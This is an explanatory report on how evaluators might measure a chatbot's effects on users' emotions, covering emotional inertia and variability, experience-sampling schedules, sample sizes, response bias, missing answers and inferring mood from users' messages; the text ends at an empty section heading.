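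Some researchers think that slowing recovery can warn of a coming depression. The idea comes from the study of complex systems such as ecosystems. A ball resting in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone nudges it. If the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly and strays further, until a small nudge sends it over the edge into another bowl. The first bowl represents a person's healthy state and the second represents depression. The slowdown before the tipping point is called critical slowing down, and it should appear in mood ratings as rising inertia and variability.

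*Critical slowing down as early warning* (Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues, 2014) reported evidence that mood may have alternative stable states of this kind. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* recounts that critical slowing down preceded relapse in a person with a history of depression who rated their mental state several times a day for almost eight months.

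Kuranova and colleagues tested recovery more directly. They compared 77 participants whose psychiatric symptoms increased over the following year with 80 who had similar symptoms at the start but stayed stable. Ninety minutes after an unpleasant event, its effect on negative affect was still detectable in the first group but not in the second. The effect was small, at about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale for the most unpleasant events. The link between individual recovery scores and later symptoms narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

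Showing that people's recovery slowed down before they became ill requires following the same people for months, because a comparison between groups cannot show change within a person. The results of such studies have been disappointing. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine of them. In one study of young adults, warning signals preceded only 36% of shifts towards worse mental health. In studies of depression, they preceded fewer than half of recurrences and remissions. The signals also appeared in roughly a quarter of people who had no shift.

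*Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* followed 37 formerly depressed people who were coming off antidepressants, with an average of 524 ratings each, and found early warning signals before about a third of recurrences. Variability rose more in people who relapsed than in those who stayed well, but inertia did not, which does not fit well with a theory of slower recovery. In *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024), rising variability preceded 23–36% of recurrences and seldom gave a false alarm. Changes in the average detected more recurrences but also gave more false alarms.

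Helmich and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. A bereavement can push someone into depression without any gradual loss of stability, some shifts do not involve a tipping point, and emotions may recover too quickly for a few prompts a day to capture.

A company that used these signals to monitor its users would get many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 users are heading for depression, and the alarm flags 40% of them and 25% of the rest. It would flag about 26 people, of whom 4 would be heading for depression. An evaluator also shouldn't treat a rise in inertia after someone starts using a chatbot as a sign that they are about to become depressed.

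### Comparing recovery with and without a conversation

Recovery time is still worth measuring for its own sake, since a person who takes three days to get over a quarrel has two more bad days than someone who takes one. To test whether a chatbot changes it, an evaluator could ask participants how they feel every 90 minutes during the day for four weeks. At the rate in Kuranova and colleagues' study, each person would report about 75 upsets, though few would be serious.

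When a participant reports an upset, they would first rate how unpleasant it was and how they feel now, because talking to the chatbot might change how bad the event seems in hindsight. The study app would then either open the chatbot or keep it closed until the next day, ideally at random (a later section explains why). It would send an extra prompt after 30 minutes, then return to the usual schedule of prompts, including one the next morning. The analyst would compare upsets in the same person that were similar in unpleasantness, initial drop in mood and time of day. The person's usual mood would be measured before they had the chatbot, so that a slow decline would not lower the standard for recovery.

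Recovery time should be measured from when the person reports the upset, whether or not a conversation follows. If users chose when to chat, upsets that cleared within 20 minutes would rarely lead to a conversation. These short upsets would end up in the comparison group and make the chatbot appear to slow recovery.

In this invented example, someone whose usual level is 60 has two similar upsets and talks to the chatbot from 6 to 6:30 pm during the second.

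| Time | Mood without a conversation | Mood with a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | 30 | 30 |
| 6:30 pm | 36 | 55 |
| 7:30 pm | 45 | 40 |
| 9 pm | 53 | 46 |
| 10:30 pm | 56 | 50 |
| 8 am | 60 | 57 |

A study that took ratings only before and after the conversation would find a gain of 25 points. If recovery means coming within 5 points of normal once, the chatbot cuts recovery time from four and a half hours to half an hour. But the improvement didn't last, and if recovery requires two readings in a row within that range, the person recovers by 10:30 pm without the conversation and not until the next morning with it. The conversation may have distracted them from the problem without resolving it, or the 6:30 rating may partly reflect how much they enjoyed the chat. Researchers who measure recovery within counselling dialogues would also miss a later drop in mood, because their data end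 when the dialogue does.

An hour of relief is still a benefit, even if it wears off. One way to include it is to add up how far the person was below their usual level and for how long. From 6 to 10:30 pm, this comes to about 58 point-hours without the conversation and 65 with it, so in this example the slower recovery slightly outweighs the relief.

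## Whether the dynamics predict well-being better than the average does

The case for measuring emotional inertia and instability rests largely on studies that link them to well-being, but those links mostly disappear once researchers account for average mood. The measures overlap because someone who recovers slowly spends more hours feeling bad, which lowers their average. If the average already captures most of what matters about someone's feelings, an evaluator could ignore inertia and instability and send participants far fewer prompts.

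### Each measure on its own

*The relation between short-term emotion dynamics and psychological well-being* (Houben, Van Den Noortgate and Kuppens, 2015) pooled 793 results from 79 articles on 11,381 people. Well-being correlated at −0.18 with variability, −0.21 with instability and −0.15 with inertia, so people with lower well-being tended to score higher on all three. Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounts for only 2–4% of the differences in well-being between people. The correlations were stronger for negative emotions than for positive ones.

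Unhappy people have both more instability and more inertia, which is possible because their variability is also higher. Higher inertia lowers instability when variability stays the same, but greater variability raises it. For example, if someone's standard deviation is 10% above another person's and their φ is 0.35 instead of 0.30, their MSSD is still 12% higher.

None of these correlations shows that the dynamics matter separately from the average. In *Emotion dynamics as indicators of maladaptive emotions in patients with cancer*, Doppenberg-Smit, Lamers and colleagues (2026) asked 132 patients to rate eight negative emotions five times a day for two weeks. On all eight emotions, patients with a depressive, anxiety or adjustment disorder had more variable ratings than the other patients (by 0.49 to 0.84 standard deviations) and higher averages (by 0.58 to 1.06). In 18% of the series, the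 patient gave the same answer every time, almost always "not at all", which puts both the average and the variability at their minimum. The study compared the groups on one measure at a time, so it cannot show whether variability adds anything to the average. Even in these separate comparisons, inertia differed between the groups for only two of the eight emotions.

### Sixteen measures against the average

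Incremental validity is what a measure adds to a prediction that already uses simpler measures. In 2019, Dejonckheere and colleagues tested it for 14 measures of how affect moves or is structured, using the same 15 studies used to show how much variability and instability overlap. They also included average positive affect and average negative affect, for a total of 16 measures. Participants typically answered ten prompts a day for a week. Questionnaires measured the outcomes, which were life satisfaction, depressive symptoms and symptoms of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves rapid and extreme mood changes.

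Used alone, each of the two averages explained at least 11% of the differences between people on every outcome, while inertia explained at most 3%. With both averages in the model, no other measure added more than 2% for depressive symptoms, 3% for life satisfaction or 7% for borderline symptoms. When the researchers also included the standard deviations of positive and negative affect, nothing else added more than about 2% for any outcome.

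They then used a statistical procedure called the lasso to choose the best combination of measures, and predicted each person's score from a model fitted to everyone else. Useless measures make these predictions worse, because the model fits coincidences that don't recur. The table shows how much of the variation between people each set of measures predicted.

| Outcome | Two averages | Averages and standard deviations | All 16 measures |
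|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

Averages alone predicted depressive symptoms and life satisfaction at least as well as averages combined with dynamic measures. For borderline symptoms, however, the best single predictor was variability in negative affect, which explained 24% of the differences between people. Researchers usually prefer the mean squared successive difference (MSSD) for this disorder because it captures sudden swings, but it did no better than the standard deviation, so the order of the readings added very little even for a condition known for unstable moods.

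The correlation between a person's positive and negative affect predicted well-being more consistently than inertia or instability did. This correlation shows whether a person's good and bad feelings behave as opposites or can occur together. The lasso selected it 64% of the time and selected no other dynamic measure more than 38% of the time. After the researchers controlled for averages and standard deviations, it was still significantly associated with depressive symptoms and life satisfaction, but it added little to the prediction. An evaluator who wants to measure more than averages and standard deviations has more reason to start with this correlation than with inertia.

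The test favours the average in one respect. Depression's main symptoms, low mood and loss of pleasure, are close to high average negative affect and low average positive affect. As Dejonckheere and colleagues point out, many of the questionnaires also ask people to sum up the past week or two, which amounts to asking for an average. The studies measured feelings and well-being over roughly the same period, so "predict" here does not mean forecast. In *Can we beat the mean?*, Dejonckheere writes that the results cast serious doubt on whether conventional research can show that emotion dynamics matter independently, but do not make them unimportant.

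*Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, the earlier film-clip experiment from the same laboratory, gave more support to inertia as a predictor. It reported that inertia of negative emotion was linked to lower well-being regardless of people's average and variability. To control for these, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to the same mean and standard deviation before estimating φ. But rescaling doesn't change the φ calculated from one person's ratings alone, so if unhappier people tend to have higher inertia, as they did in the distress data in an earlier section, they still will after rescaling. Including the averages as predictors alongside inertia is a stricter test.

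### Is the measurement too noisy?

Inertia might be a weak predictor of well-being only because researchers measure it unreliably. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects true differences rather than error, and low reliability weakens the correlations researchers observe with that measurement. If inertia had a true correlation of 0.30 with well-being and a reliability of 0.5, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.21.

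Wendt, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of Affect Dynamics*, tested the reliability of these measures with 1,192 people who gave an average of about 43 reports each. They calculated every measure twice for each person, once from odd-numbered days and once from even-numbered days, and compared the results. The average and variability were highly reliable. The more complex measures overlapped heavily with those two, so they removed the overlap and examined what remained.

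When the variance that MSSD shares with the averages and standard deviations is removed, much of what remains can be noise. Suppose 10% of the variance in MSSD is error, and the averages and standard deviations account for 78% of the total. If none of the error is part of that 78%, it makes up 10 of the remaining 22 percentage points, and the reliability of the remainder is only about 0.55.

Wendt and colleagues nevertheless found that the remainders of some complex measures were acceptably reliable. Only a few of these improved on the average and variability in predicting personality traits. Noise therefore cannot fully explain why the complex measures add so little, although personality is a different outcome from well-being.

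A person's inertia may also differ a lot from one month to the next. *A Longitudinal Examination of Stress, Affect Dynamics, and Alcohol-Related Outcomes* cites one study in which people's inertia of negative affect correlated only 0.28 with their own inertia a month later, and another in which variability of negative affect correlated 0.37 across ten years. Some of the monthly movement in inertia may be real change, but an evaluator who compares users' inertia before and after they get a chatbot should still expect many individual scores to move for reasons other than the chatbot.

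### Later tests

Later studies have produced mixed results. *Incremental validity of complex affect dynamics in adolescents*, a preprint, used a continuous-time analysis of data from 100 people aged 13 to 17 to challenge the 2019 findings. Carry-over of positive affect predicted depressive symptoms beyond the average and variance. However, participants reported three times a day for a week, so each φ came from at most 21 readings, too few for a dependable individual estimate. The result needs a larger replication before anyone builds an evaluation on it.

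In *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?*, a study of adolescent girls, variability in negative emotion had no significant link with depressive symptoms once the analysis included the average. Variability in positive emotion still had a small to medium link with symptoms at the start of the study.

*Negative affect instability predicts elevated depressive and generalized anxiety disorder symptoms* reports that instability predicts symptoms after controlling for the intensity of negative affect. This conflicts with the 2019 results less than it seems to, because instability mostly overlaps with variability, and Dejonckheere and colleagues also found that variability of negative affect added a little to the averages in predicting depressive symptoms. Support for inertia is weaker. *Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms*, from October 2026, describes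 inertia's incremental value as mixed and often small.

### What randomly timed readings can miss

All these tests calculate dynamics from readings at more or less arbitrary times. If people differ mainly in how they recover from something upsetting, most of those readings will be uninformative because nothing upsetting has just happened. An average could also hide such a difference. In laboratory research on the stress hormone cortisol, depressed people can have much the same baseline level as others, but their level takes longer to come down after a stressful task.

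The recovery study by Kuranova and colleagues fits this argument. People whose symptoms later worsened recovered more slowly, but the difference appeared only at the 90-minute reading. The two groups had reacted about equally to the event itself, and neither showed a detectable effect after three hours. An inertia score that pools every pair of readings would dilute such a brief difference.

Standard autoregressive models also treat events as random error, so they cannot separate slow recovery from a run of new troubles. Wirth, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intraindividual variability in affect (MIVA)*, instead ask people what happened and how pleasant it was. Their model estimates how strongly each person reacts to pleasant and to unpleasant events, and how quickly each kind of reaction fades. The remaining impact of an event after time t is:

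impact = pleasantness / (1 + D × t)

D is the person's rate of regulation. If D is 0.2 per hour, half the impact of an upset remains after five hours and a third after ten. In the AR(1) model, an upset that also halved in five hours would be down to a quarter after ten. The new model thus allows an upset to fade quickly at first and then slowly.

The 2026 paper tests the model on simulated people, so it cannot show whether these quantities predict well-being. Measures tied to events must still pass the test that inertia failed, which is to predict well-being better than the average does. Even so, the objection is a good reason for a chatbot study to follow people after actual upsets, as the previous section proposed, rather than rely on a φ calculated from every reading.

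### When the same person changes

Because the 2019 analysis compared different people, a measure that did badly in it could still track something important within each of them.

*Psychotherapy Process Dynamics and Their Relation to Treatment Success Do Not Differ* found that patients whose positive emotions rose on average and became less variable during treatment tended to improve clinically. But ratings have less room to vary as they approach the top of a scale, so the fall in variability may partly result from the rise in the average. The study also cannot show whether steadier emotions helped patients improve or resulted from their improvement.

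Bolzenkötter, Neubauer and Koval (2025), in *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination, Negative Affect*, tested experimentally whether an intervention changes inertia. Eight times a day for ten days, an app gave each of 91 Australians either a three-minute mindfulness exercise or a recording of background noise of similar length, chosen at random. The exercise lowered negative affect by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale and changed the inertia of negative affect by 0.01 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.10). The experiment could therefore detect a very small shift in the level of affect, but it could have missed a moderate change in inertia. Chatbot studies of similar size will probably have the same difficulty.

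A change in inertia caused by a chatbot could still matter even though inertia only weakly predicts differences in well-being between people. But the weak prediction removes the main reason to assume that it would. The correlation between high inertia and poor well-being mostly reflects the average, so an evaluator who finds that a chatbot raised users' inertia cannot conclude from that correlation that it did harm. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as a finding that users whose inertia rises go on to do worse than users with the same average whose inertia does not.

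Holding the average constant also changes the question to how people would prefer their unhappiness to be spread over time. Dana's two runs of evenings both averaged 52.5, so the chatbot had spread the same amount of unhappiness over more days. Some people would prefer one very bad evening and others three mediocre ones. An evaluator could ask users which they prefer, because a correlation between inertia and depression can't show this.

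### Which direction is good

Even a dynamic measure that mattered would be hard to use as a target, because users with very different well-being can have the same score. A user who reports 80 every evening and a user who reports 20 every evening both have an instability of zero. If the second user starts reporting an occasional 60, their variability and instability go up even though they are better off.

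Low variability can accompany severe distress. In *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, a six-month study, 37 participants had rated their psychological pain at the start. Those who reported greater maximum pain had less variable negative affect afterwards, although their average negative affect was not significantly different. The small sample and p-value of 0.04 make this weak evidence of a general pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that steady affect is healthy.

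Inertia has a similar problem, because it makes good moods last as well as bad ones. Höhn, Menne-Lothmann and colleagues (2013), in *Moment-to-Moment Transfer of Positive Emotions in Daily Life Predicts Future Course*, followed 540 women from the general population. Those whose positive affect carried over more strongly from one prompt to the next had fewer depressive symptoms over the following 14 months, after adjustment for initial symptoms. The effect was small. In two samples of depressed patients, those with more persistent positive affect before treatment were more likely to respond to it. In the first sample, responders had a carry-over coefficient about 0.1 higher than non-responders and similar to that of healthy people.

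However, *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* notes that the 2015 meta-analysis linked inertia of positive emotion to lower well-being, though less strongly than inertia of negative emotion. The paper suggests that this result may be due to laboratory studies of behaviour over short periods. In some of these, researchers filmed teenagers discussing a conflict with their parents. A teenager who keeps smiling throughout an argument may not be responding to it, whereas someone whose pleasure in a good lunch lasts into the afternoon gets more enjoyment from it.

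A single slider from unhappy to happy combines the inertia of good moods with that of bad ones. If a chatbot helped users stay in good moods longer and leave bad ones sooner, the two changes could cancel out in φ. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about positive and negative feelings separately, or by estimating one φ for when a person is above their usual level and another for when they are below it.

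The danger is greatest if a developer optimises a chatbot for stability. Suppose the chatbot learns to soothe users who bring bad news and to remind users who bring good news what could still go wrong. A user who used to rate their evenings 40, 80, 50, 70 and 60 now rates them 50, 70, 55, 65 and 60. The average is still 60 and φ is the same, but the standard deviation has halved and the MSSD has fallen by three-quarters, from 750 to 188. The user appears unchanged or better off on all four measures, even though their good evenings now rise only half as far above the average.

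## Asking users how they feel: schedules, sample sizes and response bias

An evaluator tracking users' feelings must decide when to ask, how often and with which questions. Poor choices can make a chatbot seem to change people's feelings when it has only changed which moments they report or how they answer.

### When to ask

Prompts at random times give the fairest picture of a person's day. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022) explain in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* that random moments represent someone's life the way a random sample of people represents a population, if participants answer nearly all the prompts. Random timing leaves unequal gaps between readings, so estimating inertia requires the continuous-time methods described earlier. Fixed times, such as 9 am, 1 pm, 5 pm and 9 pm, give equal gaps during the day. But participants can plan around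 them, and this schedule misses how someone feels at 11 pm, when they may be in bed talking to an AI companion. A common compromise is to divide the day into blocks and send a prompt at a random moment in each.

Randomly timed prompts seldom arrive while someone is using a chatbot. If a person is awake for 15 hours a day and spends half an hour of that with a chatbot, about one prompt in 30 will arrive during a conversation. Five prompts a day for four weeks would yield about five such readings per person. To measure how people feel just before and after they chat, the study app also has to prompt them when they open and close the chatbot.

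Readings taken only around chats cannot describe the rest of the day. Suppose Dana feels about 60 most of the time, opens the chatbot when she drops to 30 and closes it at 50. Her chat readings would alternate between 30 and 50. They would average 40, which is 20 points below her usual level, and because they alternate, her estimated inertia would be close to −1. If the chatbot then helped her get upset half as often, there would be fewer readings, but they would follow the same pattern.

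Lathia, Rachuri and colleagues, in *Contextual Dissonance*, showed how much people's answers can vary with the event that triggers a survey question. For a month, they asked 22 people about their mood through a phone app and changed the trigger each week. Negative feeling averaged 2.05 when the question followed a call or text message and 1.39 when it followed a short spell of screen use. People said they were alone in 33% to 61% of reports, depending on the trigger. The study was small and could not show whether the triggers caught different moments or changed people's answers by interrupting them differently. Either problem could arise with questions triggered by a chat.

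Random prompts can also miss short upsets. *New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology* (Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues) cites a median recovery time from stressful events of about 63 minutes for people without depression and 75 minutes for people with it. If prompts are three hours apart, many upsets will begin and end between them. One solution is a burst, in which a very low rating triggers several more prompts a few minutes apart. Unlike prompts triggered by a chat, bursts also work in a comparison group that has no chatbot. But early evidence suggests that participants find bursts burdensome and answer fewer of the prompts.

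A chatbot study therefore needs to combine sampling schedules. All participants could receive five random prompts a day and an occasional burst of prompts after a low rating, and chatbot users could also answer one or two questions when they open and close a chat. The analyst should calculate averages, variability and inertia from the random prompts alone, because the other readings over-represent times when people are upset or using the chatbot.

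### How many people, and how many readings each

Pirla and colleagues used ratings from their 7,016 app users, an average of 112 each, to work out how much data a study needs. They treated the measure calculated from all of a person's ratings as the true value, then drew smaller samples of people and ratings to see how often they could still detect a known correlation. With 200 people and 20 ratings each, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 was at least 80% for most measures.

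| Measure | Ratings needed per person, with 200 people |
|---|---|
| Average | 5–10 |
| Variability | 5–10 |
| Instability | 20 |
| Inertia | More than 40 |

Even 40 may be too few for inertia, because Pirla and colleagues constructed the outcomes to correlate with the inertia calculated from all of a person's ratings, which still contains a good deal of random error. A real outcome would correlate with the person's true inertia, and that correlation would be harder to detect.

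The best spacing also depends on the measure. For a person's average, ten ratings scattered over several weeks were more accurate than 30 consecutive ones, because a single week may be unusually good or bad. For inertia, closely spaced and evenly spread ratings did about equally well, and both were slightly better than ratings picked at random. The choice between these two schedules still matters in a chatbot study, because researchers cannot tell from ratings three days apart whether comfort from an afternoon chat lasts until the evening.

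These figures assume a medium-sized correlation, and a chatbot's effect may well be smaller. In a trial with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a chatbot. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference a third as large would take about nine times as many people. Measuring instability would then require 1,800 people with 20 ratings each, and measuring inertia would require 1,800 with more than 40 each. Even with perfect measurement, a study would need nearly 800 people, compared with the 981 in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

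A study usually needs fewer ratings in total if it recruits more people instead of asking each person more often. According to Pirla and colleagues' calculator, detecting a correlation of 0.20 with variability takes either 240 people with 40 ratings each or 510 people with five each. The second option needs about a quarter as many ratings. For inertia, however, extra ratings per person helped more than extra people.

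However, Pirla and colleagues calculated a separate autocorrelation for each person. For multilevel models, Tuerlinckx and colleagues report that the number of ratings is critical for estimating carry-over, but the number of people usually matters more for testing whether carry-over differs between groups. A trial that tests whether chatbot users have higher carry-over than a control group should therefore recruit as many people as it can, as long as each person provides enough ratings for the model to work.

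### People who favour the ends of the scale

Two people who feel equally bad may choose 5 and 20 on the same slider if one of them has an extreme response style, a tendency to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question is about. *Affect dynamics or response bias?*, by Henninger, Menegola and colleagues, tested whether this tendency affects measures of emotion dynamics by reanalysing ten experience-sampling datasets with 1,254 people. The study estimated each person's response style from questionnaires largely unrelated to mood, such as ones about conscientiousness, and compared it with the person's mood ratings.

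People who favoured the ends of scales had more variable mood ratings. A one-unit increase in extreme response style, which is a large difference between people, was associated with a standard deviation about 13% higher. If inertia is the same, the MSSD is about 27% higher. Some of these people may have stronger feelings, but the result suggests that part of measured emotional variability comes from how people habitually answer questionnaires.

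Henninger and colleagues found no link with inertia. They think this is partly because people in these datasets differed very little in inertia, which left little for response style to explain. Another reason to expect a weak link is that stretching all of someone's ratings away from their average leaves φ unchanged.

Random assignment removes much of this bias from a comparison between groups, because both groups should contain about the same mix of extreme and cautious responders. Response style then won't create a difference between them on average. In a survey that compares people who chose a companion app with people who didn't, the mix may differ between the groups, so response style could create a difference.

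But random assignment balances the groups only at the start. If extreme responders find the chatbot irritating and drop out, the remaining chatbot users will appear to have steadier moods. The chatbot could also change how people use the scale. Someone who spends a month with a companion that calls every setback devastating may start rating ordinary disappointments near the bottom.

People may also adjust their standards. Stone and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which some groups received more painful pressure than others, but all gave the same average pain rating. Participants had apparently rated each stimulus relative to the others they received. It is unclear whether people rate their daily mood this way. If they do, a chatbot that made every day a little better could leave the average rating unchanged, because users would come to treat the better days as normal.

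### Answers that go missing

Participants in experience-sampling studies typically answer 70–85% of prompts. Missed prompts have little effect on an average if they occur at random, but they affect estimates of inertia more, because inertia is calculated from pairs of consecutive readings. Someone who answers 75% of prompts at random completes only about 56% of those pairs.

Gaps in responses are more serious when they depend on mood, especially if the chatbot changes when they occur. Suppose people in both groups of a trial have a mood score of 60 for 80% of the time and 30 for the rest, so the true average is 54 and the chatbot has no effect. Everyone answers 80% of prompts when they feel fine. When upset, people without the chatbot answer 50%, while people with it answer only 20% because they are absorbed in a conversation.

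| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 74% | 68% |
| True average | 54 | 54 |
| Recorded average | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Recorded standard deviation | 10.3 | 7.1 |

The chatbot appears to raise mood by 2.3 points and cut variability by nearly a third. Researchers would have little reason to suspect a problem from the response rates, since both are close to the usual range.

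It is hard to know how often this happens. Stone and colleagues report that people skip more prompts while drinking or exercising, and that there is little evidence that mood affects whether they answer. But researchers cannot see someone's mood at a skipped prompt. *Never miss a beep*, which analysed missed prompts among 592 people, had to use the mood at the last answered prompt instead. This method would not detect someone who was fine at noon, had a quarrel at one and ignored the prompt at two.

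In *Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols*, a four-week experiment with 395 people, participants answered more prompts when the app held each one until they next unlocked their phone. They answered later, but the feelings they reported did not differ. Waiting until someone finishes a chat is riskier, because the conversation may change the feeling the prompt was meant to measure. Analysts should treat such an answer as a measure of how the person felt after a chat.

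In chatbot studies, usage logs show whether someone was chatting when they missed a prompt. An analyst can use this information, along with the time of day, to estimate the missing ratings. The estimates will still be too high if people skip prompts during chats when they feel worse than in their other chats. The analyst can lower the estimates by 5 or 10 points to check whether such a bias would change the conclusion.

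### One question or several

Answering a single slider question takes a few seconds, but each answer contains a lot of random error. Tuerlinckx and colleagues describe two estimates of this error from the same data. Repeating the question at the end of the questionnaire gave an estimate of 27% of the total variability in ratings, while a statistical model gave 30–50%.

Random error makes feelings look more variable and less persistent than they are. If a person's true φ is 0.50, the estimate will be about 0.37 when 27% of the variance is error and 0.25 when half of it is. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the error shrinks the difference between groups too. With the same amounts of error, a chatbot that raised φ by 0.10 would appear to raise it by only 0.05–0.07.

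Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the error. With three equally good questions whose errors are unrelated, the error share would fall from 27% to 11%, and the estimated φ would rise from 0.37 to about 0.45. But an average can hide real changes. Someone who is angry but not sad at noon, and sad but not angry in the evening, might have the same negative-affect score both times. Tuerlinckx and colleagues also cite research in which single questions captured momentary changes in mood well and did better than longer scales on several criteria.

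One question about pleasant feelings and one about unpleasant feelings would be a reasonable minimum for a chatbot study, since a single slider mixes the inertia of good and bad moods. A third question could cover arousal. Repeating one question at the end of a few questionnaires would show how much random error the ratings contain and whether that error differs between groups.

Participants also need to know which moment the question is about. In a small interview study by Stone and colleagues, 68% of people with minimal training said they had rated the moment just before the researchers called, compared with 98% of people with more thorough training.

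### When asking changes the answer

Asking people about their feelings several times a day can change those feelings. Tuerlinckx and colleagues note that numerous studies have found such effects, called reactivity. Someone rating their mood may notice that they are tense and go for a walk, or may start to dwell on the tension. They may also grow bored and answer carelessly. An evaluator who compares the first week of a study with the fourth could mistake any of these changes for an effect of the chatbot.

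Comparing chatbot users with a control group that answers the same prompts removes any change that both groups share. But if the prompts do some of what a chatbot does, such as getting people to put a feeling into words, the control group will benefit too, and the trial will underestimate the chatbot's effect on people outside the study. Researchers could check this by assigning some people in each group to answer questions only at the start and end. If the chatbot's effect on the final answers is larger among people who received no daily prompts, the prompts probably reduced the measured effect in the others.

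### A chatbot that asks the questions itself

It would be convenient for the chatbot to ask users how they feel. But no study seems to have compared the answers users give a chatbot with the answers they give on a separate screen, and there are good reasons to expect a difference.

Stone and colleagues point out that people answer survey questions partly by the rules of conversation. They try to be helpful and say what seems relevant, so a participant who feels calm now may report the anger of an hour ago because it seems more worth mentioning. This tendency is probably stronger in an actual conversation. A user who has just received 20 minutes of sympathy may also feel it would be rude to say they are no better.

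Question wording is another source of bias. A language model that writes its own questions might ask one user "How are you feeling?" and another "Are you feeling a bit better now?", which encourages a yes. The chatbot may also respond to a low rating with extra comfort, which makes the measurement part of the treatment, and the control group does not receive that comfort.

It is safer to ask users on a separate screen, with the same wording every time and in every group, and to hide the ratings from the chatbot. A developer who wants the chatbot to ask could first compare the two methods by randomly assigning each conversation to one of them. If users consistently report feeling better when the chatbot asks, the developer should not treat the two kinds of rating as equivalent.

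## Inferring how users feel from what they write

Text-based affect inference means estimating how a person feels from what they write. Many users will never answer a questionnaire, but nearly all of them leave timestamped messages. Using these messages would let an evaluator study every user of a chatbot instead of a few hundred volunteers, and look back at conversations from before anyone planned a study. It also doesn't rely on survey prompts, which people may ignore when they are busy chatting, but it gives no readings for the hours when they aren't writing.

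### One message, three methods

Suppose Dana types: "Great, Sam took credit for my work again. I'm fine, just not looking forward to tomorrow."

The oldest method is a word list. The NRC valence, arousal and dominance lexicon scores each word on those three dimensions, where dominance is how much in control a person feels. A program looks up each word in a message and averages the scores. Suppose the list contains five of Dana's words, with these invented valence scores from 0 to 1: great 0.95, fine 0.80, credit 0.70, tomorrow 0.55 and work 0.50. They average 0.70, or 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 9, so the program rates an unhappy message as fairly pleasant. It scores the literal meaning of "great" and cannot detect that someone else took the credit. Words missing from the list are left out of the average. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, found that this lexicon covered 72%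 of the words and symbols in a collection of short personal essays.

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, used one that estimates the probability that a message is negative, neutral or positive, and they converted the three probabilities into a score from 0 to 10:

score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

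If the classifier gives Dana's message probabilities of 0.6 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for positive, the score is 2.5. This is much closer to how she feels, but the formula mixes up how bad a feeling is with how sure the classifier is. "I'm slightly annoyed" might get 0.95 for negative and 0.05 for neutral, so its score would be 0.25, which looks far worse than Dana's. A score of 5 can mean that a message is neutral or that it is equally likely to be very good or very bad.

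An evaluator can also send the message to a language model, describe the scale and ask for a rating. The model might recognise the sarcasm and answer with a valence of 3 and an arousal of 5 out of 9. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, tried many versions of this request. Asking for an emotion word and converting it into numbers worked about as well as asking for numbers directly, or slightly better. The models tended to exaggerate feelings, so the researchers told them to choose the weakest one that the text supported. They also showed the model some of the same person's earlier texts with that person's own ratings. Increasing these examples from 10 to 20 raised the correlation with self-rated valence from 0.617 to 0.661. But this version still needs a questionnaire to collect some self-ratings from each user.

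### Estimates and self-ratings of the same moment

Quan's two-week study of PAIR, an emotion-regulation companion, directly tested this method in a chatbot. Its 19 participants were aged 18 to 33, and none was receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. In each of the 1,093 sessions, a participant described an event and rated their own valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same three ratings from the description, and the app hid these estimates so they could not influence the participant. After a guided conversation of about ten turns, both the participant and the model gave new ratings.

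| | Correlation before the conversation | Average error before, in points | Correlation after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.669 | 1.20 | 0.614 |
| Dominance | 0.538 | 1.30 | 0.495 |
| Arousal | 0.236 | 1.65 | 0.175 |

The NRC word list reached only 0.318 for valence and 0.016 for arousal. PAIR prompted a language model to work through a psychological theory of how people appraise events, including what the person had wanted and how well they could cope. The same model reached 0.640 for valence without these steps, so most of the improvement over the word list came from using a language model rather than from the steps.

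These estimates drew on more than the message. Each participant had first answered seven questions about their life and rated one past event as an example. Every evening, the system also summarised the participant's corrections and any consistent gap between its estimates and their ratings, for use the next day. An evaluator who has only chat logs should probably expect lower accuracy. But participants spoke in a fifth of the sessions and PAIR kept only the transcripts, losing the tone of voice that might have helped it estimate arousal.

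The model's errors in estimating arousal were large enough to reverse the direction of the change. Participants' own ratings of arousal rose by 0.33 points on average during a conversation. The model's estimates were 0.13 points too low beforehand and 1.10 too low afterwards, so estimated arousal fell by about 0.63. Someone with only the estimates would conclude that the conversations calmed people down, when people reported feeling more activated. Valence rose by 0.53 points in the self-ratings but by only about 0.18 in the estimates.

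The change in valence also depended on how people felt at the start. Valence rose by 1.34 points in sessions that began at 4 or below and fell by 0.11 in those that began at 7 or above. Some of this would happen without a chatbot, because very low moods tend to improve and someone already at 8 has little room to rise. PAIR had no comparison group that could separate this from the effect of the conversation.

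### Feeling understood is not a check on accuracy

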